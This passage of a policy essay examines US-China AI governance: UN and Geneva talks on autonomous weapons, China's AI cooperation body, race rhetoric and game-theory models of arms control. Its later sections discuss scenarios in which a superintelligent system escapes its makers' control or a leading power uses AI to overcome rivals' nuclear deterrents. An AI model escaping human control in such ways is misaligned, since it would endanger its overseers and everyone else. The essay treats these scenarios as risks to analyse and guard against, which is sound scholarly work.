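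China's Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, three days after the American plan. It is longer and more practical, with 13 points on topics such as computing infrastructure, shared data, open-source models, technical standards and training for developing countries. It supports the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance. At the same conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi first promoted the idea in person at the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea, after Trump had flown home. Xi argued that such a body could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

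Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) also names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia as signatories. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and reports ten African and twelve Asian members. None of the founders in these reports signed the San Francisco Declaration. The organisation will be based in Shanghai and will promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". These aims do not commit members to limit any AI system or admit inspectors.

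The benefits are clearer. The day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, along with cooperation through the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), from a Greek technology news site, reports that he also objected to stretching national security in AI and to placing one country's security above others'. So far, the organisation therefore looks more like a development club than an arms control body. Its members could later adopt common safety rules, but among the founders named in press reports, only China has a leading AI industry.

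Beijing applied the same principles to Pax Silica. The day after the San Francisco signing, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning spoke against "forming exclusive groupings" in AI, wording close to that of the 2023 initiative. China's own import barriers and mineral controls do not fit this principle well. Chinese officials present most of these measures as a response to American pressure, though the bans on foreign platforms came before that pressure.

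Chinese scholars can be more relaxed about the split than Chinese diplomats. Chen and Chen (2025) argue in *Divergence without divorce* that China and the United States are drifting apart in frontier research and in their philosophies of governance, but still converging where products need common standards. They recommend clear red lines around sensitive fields such as military AI, and cooperation elsewhere. They wrote for a think tank run by the state newspaper *China Daily*, and they assign nearly all the blame to Washington. Even so, their proposal accepts that some separation will last, which official Chinese statements avoid.

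### Russia, the European Union and states that hedge

Russia's national AI strategy, which Vladimir Putin approved in 2019 and updated in 2024, aims for technological independence. Russia has also joined China's organisation and resisted new limits on weapons, arguing that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. When a UN General Assembly committee considered the subject in 2023, the Russian delegate complained that the text would undermine the expert group already working in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia can block any result in the Geneva group, which decides by consensus, but has no such veto in the General Assembly.

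The European Union (EU) has the most detailed domestic AI law. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes stricter duties on riskier systems, and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission of such a model, assess its dangers and report serious incidents. The act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives the EU no common policy on weapons. Austria, Belgium and Ireland have campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons, while Poland abstained when the General Assembly voted on the subject in 2025. No EU member signed the San Francisco Declaration, and the EU adopted its own strategy of digital partnerships in June 2025.

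Many other governments hedge, keeping ties with both powers so that neither can dictate terms. Indonesia and Brazil joined the Chinese-led organisation, but their developers may still want Nvidia processors, and both countries face the same American licence requirement as Singapore. India and the Emirates signed in San Francisco, but they also belong to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. Hedging could help diplomacy, since these states have reasons to keep both powers talking. But it also gives them reasons to avoid any agreement that would make them enforce one power's rules on the other's companies.

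### Civilian forums

The United Nations has the only AI governance bodies open to every state. In August 2025 the General Assembly created, without a vote, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual assessment of evidence, without prescribing policy. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments and others, and its first two sessions are set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Their mandate covers only the non-military use of AI, so even a successful Dialogue would leave weapons to other forums.

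The early consensus did not last. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate considered the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although two of its members were American scientists. A wider split appeared on 25 November 2026, when the committee that handles economic questions voted on a draft about the UN's role in civilian AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected. Fewer than half of the participating states therefore supported it. Despite their quarrels over regulation, Washington and Brussels were closer to each other on this question than to the draft's supporters.

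Two series of AI summits take place outside the UN. One began with a meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England and has since expanded to cover economic development. The other, on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), began in The Hague. Neither produces binding agreements. Governments choose whether to endorse a statement at the end of each summit, and the choices of the United States and China have varied from one summit to the next.

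| Meeting | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| AI summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| AI summit, Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 states and the EU | Yes | No |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 states | Yes | No |
| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 states | No | Yes |
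| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states present | No | No |
| AI summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 states and organisations at first | Yes | Yes |

Both powers endorsed three of the seven statements, only one endorsed three others, and neither endorsed the A Coruña text. Joint endorsements resumed in New Delhi after a gap following 2023, which would be unexpected if separation were steadily driving the powers into different forums. The New Delhi statement was voluntary, however, and dealt mostly with access to AI and its economic benefits. Support for the REAIM texts declined more clearly, from both powers to one and then to none. Those texts became more specific over time, which may have reduced support regardless of changes in the chip trade.

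### Votes on military AI

UN votes give a better record of positions, because states must vote for, vote against or abstain on the same text. The General Assembly's First Committee votes on draft arms resolutions before the full Assembly does. Attendance differs between the two, so small changes in the totals mean little. The 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons received 164 votes in favour in committee but 152 in the Assembly. A similar resolution received 166 votes in favour in the Assembly in 2024, with 3 against and 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

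| Subject and vote | For–against–abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee, November 2023 | 164–5–8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI in general, Assembly, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | For | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, Assembly, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Not against | Against |
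| Autonomous weapons, committee, October 2026 | 163–5–9 | Against | Abstained | Against |

These votes do not follow the division into technology blocs. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea among the opponents of the 2025 text on autonomous weapons. Of the nine US partners that later signed in San Francisco, only Israel also opposed it, and none of the others abstained. China and its partners were divided too, as Russia and Belarus opposed the text, China abstained, and Brazil has been among the leading advocates of a treaty.

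Possession of nuclear weapons better explains the votes against the resolution on AI in nuclear command. Six of the nine states that opposed it have nuclear arsenals: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed having one. The resolution demanded human control over nuclear command systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed government could accept human control but refuse to endorse elimination, so a vote against the resolution is poor evidence that a government wants machines to make launch decisions.

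The timing also suggests that separation was not the main cause of the American votes. The United States imposed its broad chip controls in October 2022, but voted for the autonomous-weapons resolution a year later and for a resolution on military AI in 2024. It reversed both positions in 2025, after Trump took office. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the military AI text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The resolution only invited states to exchange views for three days and asked UN officials to summarise the discussion. The administration was objecting to where it thought such talks might lead, and a future administration could reverse the vote as quickly as this one did.

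China's abstentions are harder to interpret. In a 2018 paper, China supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as systems that act without any human involvement and cannot be stopped once started. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, and a drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would fall outside the ban. In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French research institute Ifri calls China's position a calculated ambiguity and explains that China favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". China gives up little by taking this position while the United States and Russia are blocking such an instrument.

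### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The talks closest to producing an arms control agreement on AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as one banning lasers designed to blind, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia, so the rival powers already have a shared forum. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

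In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. By September 2025, 42 countries considered that draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 5 September 2026 all 128 parties agreed on a text defining the weapons. States have often struggled to agree on definitions in arms control, but the rival powers agreed on this one despite their other divisions.

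They remained far apart on what to do with it. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to open negotiations on a set of rules. In early October, the United States proposed a five-year process that would end in a non-binding document. Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a binding document within a year. On 29 October, the First Committee voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus against.

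The CCW's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on the 21st. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, states that around 100 countries support binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. The parties gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

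Both had reason for their view. The experts may now draft an instrument rather than only elements of one, and the deadline is three years earlier than the American proposal would have set. But the parties avoided the word "negotiate" and left the legal status open, and the same states can use the consensus rule again in 2028. Activists quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blamed the United States and Russia for the weak language. Max Tegmark, founder of the campaign group Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year".

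The conflict between Russia and the West did affect the proceedings directly. Excélsior reports that before the conference Moscow fought over procedure to keep the EU from using the event to condemn the war in Ukraine. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), diplomats said that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Nakamitsu regretted that these disputes had prevented any review of how well states were applying the convention. The quarrel had nothing to do with AI, but it took up time in a forum that had only five days.

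### Domestic regulation and limits on weapons

Differences in how governments regulate AI at home predict little about arms control. China requires public chatbots to follow state rules on political content, the EU protects consumers and fundamental rights, and the Trump administration wants few restrictions on developers. These differences would probably prevent a treaty on acceptable chatbot answers, but a treaty on which machines may fire a missile would not need to settle them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987 and destroyed the missiles it covered without resolving their disagreements about private property and free speech.

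Domestic law matters more for agreements about how companies develop AI. A government can pass on a warning about a dangerous model only if it knows about the model. The EU can require developers to report large models and serious incidents, and the Chinese government can demand almost any information from a Chinese firm. A government that relied on voluntary disclosure would have less to share. Governments would need even stronger powers to limit training, because private companies own most of the compute. Each rival would need a law that covered its own developers, though the laws would not have to be identical.

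The military exclusions in civilian rules also make arms control harder. The EU's act, the UN panel and the Global Dialogue all leave out military AI, while the Geneva talks cover weapons but have no authority over the general-purpose models that might run inside them. Because a developer can sell the same model to a bank and an army, a limit on training would affect both uses. None of these forums has a mandate to negotiate such a limit.

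### Whether rival forums block treaties

Critics argue that the growing number of forums lets governments choose the one where they are least likely to face pressure. Russia's behaviour supports this argument. It defended the Geneva group against the General Assembly in 2023 and then obstructed business in Geneva in 2026. China can promote its own organisation when a UN text displeases it, and the United States can tell its partners that Pax Silica already handles AI security. A government that wants to avoid commitments can also attend every meeting and cite its attendance as a sign of good faith.

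Duplication is a more ordinary problem. Besides the CCW and REAIM, governments have discussed military AI in informal consultations in New York and in the separate exchanges that the General Assembly approved for Geneva. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the UN announced another initiative on the subject in October 2026. A small foreign ministry may have one diplomat to cover all of these. Human Rights Watch nevertheless wanted discussions in the Assembly, because every UN member can take part there and raise questions that the CCW talks have neglected, such as ethics and the spread of weapons to armed groups.

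The Geneva talks produced so little for a different reason. Some of the main military powers did not want binding rules, and the consensus rule allowed them to block any. All the main military powers took part, and the talks had an agreed definition and a draft that more than 70 states considered ready for negotiation. Moving the talks would change which states could block a treaty, but it would not make the opponents want one. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officers now want states to prepare for a process outside the UN framework. Canada led such a process on landmines after the CCW had produced only weak rules in 1996. More than 160 states joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and by December 2025 several members were reportedly planning to leave.

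A deal between Washington and Beijing would not need a common forum. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their main nuclear limits directly, while each led its own military alliance and economic bloc. There is a small example in AI. In September 2024, China declined to endorse the REAIM statement in Seoul, which included a passage on human control over nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi agreed to much the same principle in a meeting with President Joe Biden. A government may be willing to agree in private with a rival to something it will not sign in a text drafted by the rival's allies.

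Forums matter more when a deal has to bind other countries. If the United States and China limited AI training on their own territory, developers might rent data centres in Brazil, India or the Gulf. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced a similar problem. American and Soviet diplomats worked out most of the text between themselves, and in August 1967 they presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva that included members of both alliances and eight non-aligned states. Each superpower then pressed its own allies to join, which suggests that blocs can sometimes help spread an agreement that their leaders want. The method worked less well on countries outside the blocs. Brazil joined only in 1998, and India never has.

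## Whether separation and race rhetoric make the competition zero-sum

The leaders of the two blocs can bring their allies into an agreement only if they want one themselves. American officials often describe AI as a race with a single winner, and a government that took this literally would see no point in a treaty. Separation could strengthen that belief by removing trade that both countries profit from, and the belief could then justify more separation.

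### Who calls AI a race

American fears of losing to China in AI date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in the field by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces what followed. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS said the AI contest was at least as consequential as the space race. Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. By 2023, researchers at the AI Now Institute thought that the race with China had gone from an occasional talking point to an institutional position, which companies and security officials used to resist antitrust and privacy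 rules.

What counts as winning the AI race has changed over the years. Early warnings concerned technological leadership in general. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, officials in the Biden administration began to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that a congressional commission proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted democracies to get there before authoritarian states. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. For them, winning means that the world runs on American chips and software. Trump himself has continued to describe AI as a race, claiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum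 and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

Race rhetoric does not always favour separation, because the two meanings of winning lead to different policies. As AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains, a government preparing for a war fought with AI would guard its best systems, even from third countries that might leak them. A government that wanted economic supremacy would treat AI more like oil than nuclear weapons and have reason to sell it widely. Washington has done some of both, withholding the newest chips from China while licensing the older H200.

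In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, examines the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. He argues that this narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion with approval. In April 2026, he and three colleagues followed up with *When the chips are down*, which examines how technology companies used the narrative.

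A Transformer article by one of those colleagues gives many examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided the claim was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules. Anthropic and Nvidia both cited the need to stay ahead of China, Anthropic to argue for tighter chip controls and Nvidia to argue for looser ones.

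A company can profit from a true warning, however, so these motives do not settle whether China is racing.

### What China says and does

Chinese policy documents give little support to the idea of a race to AGI. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no visible effort to pool the country's compute in one programme, as a state project to build AGI by scaling up would need to. Chinese laboratories also have less money than American ones. Zhipu AI, whose chief executive wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke concluded in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential advisers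 did not expect AGI soon, and that the real race was between American companies.

China's ambition to lead in AI is much easier to document. Abiri (2025) collects several examples in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China must occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, that AI was a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Abiri concludes that party leaders frame AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival.

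His quotations support only the weaker claim that Xi wanted China to lead and to stop depending on foreign suppliers. A government can want both without treating every American gain as a Chinese loss. At the same 2025 meeting, Xi also warned of the technology's unprecedented risks. Gao's phrase is closer to the American language, but one scientist's article is weak evidence of what the leadership believes.

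Public documents also cannot rule out a secret programme, and as Abiri notes, outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from its public messages and successive drafts of its rules. China may be holding back because it lacks chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to stake everything on ever-larger training runs, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If the chip shortage is the main reason, American controls may be keeping China out of a race that it would join once its own factories could supply enough chips. Washington would then be wrong to assume that China's present restraint reflects a lasting preference.

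Critics have also said that the race narrative overstates what Chinese developers can do, according to *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*. This objection has looked weaker since DeepSeek's R1 came close to a leading American model in early 2025. The narrative could still be wrong about China's aims, even if it is roughly right about its laboratories' abilities.

### How rhetoric could bind negotiators

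A leader who has promised victory may face a political backlash for accepting a limit. Senator Bernie Sanders faced a similar backlash in spring 2026, when he appeared at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of an advocacy group funded by Meta claimed that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real danger to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

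Yet Transformer adds that within days *The Wall Street Journal* reported plans for Bessent to lead official AI talks with China. He later announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on human control of military AI. His public position evidently did not stop him from negotiating. The vagueness of "winning" may have helped, since an American president can set up a hotline or accept a rule on weapons while still claiming to lead. A cap on training compute would be harder to reconcile with a promise of dominance, because it would stop the leader too.

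Deregulation may create a more lasting obstacle. The argument for it, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", is that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead of its rival. He says this assumes that a lead will last, that regulation slows developers appreciably, and that the extra speed makes the country safer. Against the first assumption, he cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The figures are almost two years old, but they show that a lead can shrink quickly. Against the second, he argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, although much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation.

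Opponents of AI regulation have used race arguments in fights over particular laws. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made a similar case in Congress. The House passed the ban, but it never became law. AI companies and their investors would have had commercial reasons to oppose regulation even if China had no AI industry.

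If Washington has promised not to restrict AI developers, its diplomats cannot easily offer China limits on what those developers build. Each government can also cite the other's leniency to justify its own, which is what Abiri means by "mutually assured" deregulation.

The Chinese half of this argument is only partly convincing. In July 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, along with an accuracy requirement that developers could not have met. They kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content rules. Beijing eased its rules to help its companies, but it still has much more control over them than Washington has over American ones, and could probably impose a negotiated limit faster.

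Rhetoric also affects how each government judges the other's intentions. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that democracies could turn superiority in AI into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such language gives Beijing and Moscow clear reason to fear for their security. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan, with its talk of a race, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

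Separation gives Beijing firmer grounds for that suspicion than one person's remark does. Export controls cost American companies sales, so they are better evidence of American intentions than a speech. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its export blacklist, and that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. Both steps reduced contact with the researchers most likely to support cooperation. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may start if it becomes convinced that the United States is.

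### The argument that the winner takes everything

These fears would be justified if the first country to build very capable AI could permanently dominate all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and reconstructs it from its proponents' statements.

The argument starts with AI systems that can do AI research. Once they do most of it, progress no longer depends on how fast human scientists can work, and better systems produce their successors more quickly. A small lead could then become very large. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six months make the leader 64 times as capable. This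 is why Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

The leader would next apply its systems to weapons. Proponents mention swarms of autonomous drones, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences so cheap and numerous that a nuclear strike would fail. Nuclear deterrence matters most because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities cannot be forced to submit. If AI removed that protection, the leader could threaten or attack rival AI programmes to prevent anyone from catching up. Aschenbrenner expected the United States to offer China a deal only once it was clearly winning. China would accept limits on AI in exchange for peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

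On this view, chip controls are worthwhile even if they slow China by only a few months, and a treaty that closed the gap would be a serious mistake. The contest would be very nearly zero-sum, because one government would gain control and the other would lose its independence. Few of the steps in this argument have been tested. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents already do important work in AI engineering, but this does not show that research can accelerate without limit or that faster research would produce a way to defeat submarines carrying nuclear missiles.

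Several critics doubt a monopoly would last. A writer for Australia's Lowy Institute expects Chinese laboratories to follow soon after an American superintelligence, much as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. Spies could shorten the delay by stealing a model. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

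China has caught up in the past, but proponents of the dominance argument expect this pattern to end once machines do the research, so China's record does not fully answer them. However, their argument requires every step to be correct, including the claim that the leader could defeat nuclear deterrence. If any step is wrong, the leader would have a strong position that others could still contest.

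### The Manhattan Trap and the triple risk

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability at almost everything, would be self-defeating. They grant that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act rationally to survive, and they base their argument on these assumptions.

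If ASI would leave China defenceless, Beijing has a strong motive to stop an American project before it finishes, through cyberattack, a limited strike on data centres or theft. Good security would keep China from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but it would also make force more attractive.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this. China might not realise what ASI could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its project, but the data centres, energy use and supply chains would be hard to conceal, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might refrain from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to slow down for safety.

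Even an undisturbed project could escape its makers' control. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of a great power would be just as dangerous to the country that built it. Since a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability, engineers would have little time to check whether their safety methods still worked. Success would also be politically dangerous, because the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

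Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, and races only if it expects the other to. In the first section's table, by contrast, each side did best by racing while the other held back. Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps these last two figures, but that would contradict their own definition.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even quite imperfect verification could be enough.

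The result depends heavily on how bad officials think a race would be. Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how a selfish government might still build ASI. Suppose Washington thinks that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States does not. If Washington considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build ASI. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse that choice.

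An official who believed ASI would give a decisive advantage but dismissed the risks of war and loss of control would still most prefer to race while the other side did not, and so would still face the original dilemma. One who did not expect ASI at all, as several of Trump's advisers apparently do not, would see little reason either to race for it or to ban it. *The Manhattan Trap*'s argument is therefore strongest against people who accept all its premises, and there may be few of them in government.

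Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic only about agreements on ASI projects. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail because military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart. They thought an ASI project would stand out from ordinary commercial development. That distinction is less clear now that companies sell coding agents that also help build the next generation of models.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, put more weight on misjudgement than on rational calculation. They list three risks of a race: the United States could lose it, a war could break out, or humanity could lose control of the winning system. Missiles and aircraft can be counted, but nobody can measure AI ability very accurately, so two governments might each enter a crisis expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues do not regard a preventive war as inevitable, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence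 as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They worry more about a moment when one side could plainly see the other's systems rapidly improving themselves.

They also answer Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives the United States time to work on safety. For that to work, Washington would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, want to use its lead for safety, and then persuade or force Beijing to accept its terms. The Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead for safety, and a country that had been told it was fighting for survival might find it hard to slow down when it was close to winning.

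They see a clear common interest in keeping AI under control. Neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share methods for preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would not require a treaty or an inspection. It could become contentious if the same research also made models more capable, but the Cold War example shows that even bitter rivals can have interests that are not zero-sum.

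### What fragmentation costs

The two countries also have an economic interest in avoiding complete separation. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2021 that technological fragmentation could cost many economies about 5% of their output through trade barriers in high-tech sectors, less efficient use of labour and capital, and slower spread of foreign knowledge. In January 2023, IMF staff reviewed the research and put the long-term cost of trade fragmentation at between 0.2% and 7% of world output, and at up to 12% in some countries once technological decoupling was included. A 2022 World Trade Organization working paper simulated a world split into two blocs up to 2040, using a model in which companies learn from the goods they import. Poorer regions lost the most, up to about 12%.

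The wide range reflects different assumptions about how complete the split is and how much knowledge spreads through trade. These models cover whole economies and predate most of the AI boom, so they cannot show what separate AI industries would cost. They do suggest that both sides would lose, which could not happen in a strictly zero-sum contest.

A government might accept such a loss if its rival lost more. Political scientists call what a state gets its absolute gain, and what it gets compared with others its relative gain. If separation cost the United States 4 units and China 10, an American government that cared only about its own prosperity would oppose it. One that valued each unit of Chinese loss at half a unit of American gain would count a net benefit of 1 unit.

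### A worked example of relative gains

A hypothetical example shows how concern about relative gains can undo an agreement. If both states restrain their AI development, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one races, it gets 2.5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. When neither state cares about relative gains, this is a trust dilemma, because each does better when both show restraint than when it races alone.

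If each state subtracts *r* times its rival's payoff from its own, where *r* measures how much it resents the rival's gains, mutual restraint is worth 3 − 3*r* to each. Racing alone is still worth 2.5, because the rival gets nothing. Restraint holds only if 3 − 3*r* is at least 2.5, so *r* can be at most 1/6. A state will therefore break the agreement if it minds its rival's gains more than a sixth as much as it values its own.

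Now suppose that restraint also allows trade worth 1 to each side. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 4*r*, and the limit rises to 3/8, so losing that trade makes restraint more fragile. The table also shows how confident a state must be that its rival will keep the agreement before restraint becomes the better choice.

| *r* | Restraint by both, no trade | Restraint by both, with trade | Racing alone | Confidence needed, no trade | Confidence needed, with trade |
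|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 67% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 85% | 51% |
| 1/6 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| 3/8 | 1.88 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Restraint fails | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | Restraint fails | Restraint fails |

Only the last row is zero-sum. At *r* = 1, each state's gain exactly equals the other's loss in every outcome, and trade adds nothing because the two benefits cancel out. But without trade, restraint fails at much lower values of *r*. Between 1/6 and 1, both states would still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, yet each would cheat if it could. Race rhetoric could therefore do serious damage by raising *r* only a little, without persuading anyone that the contest is completely zero-sum.

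Trade helps in this example only because it depends on restraint. If the two states traded whether or not they raced, each would get 1 more in every outcome and the limit would go back to 1/6. Current trade is closer to this second case. Washington does not make H200 licences depend on limits to Chinese AI development, and Beijing does not supply rare earths in return for American restraint. These sales therefore do not reward restraint now. Ending them would be costly, and negotiators would lose the chance to make them conditional on restraint later.

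The size of the danger also matters. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 − 10*r* and racing alone is worth 2, so an agreement holds until *r* reaches 0.8. If leaders came to believe that a race would probably end in war or a loss of control, they could strongly resent each other's gains and still keep an agreement. Evidence about those dangers might therefore do more for arms control than a revival of trade.

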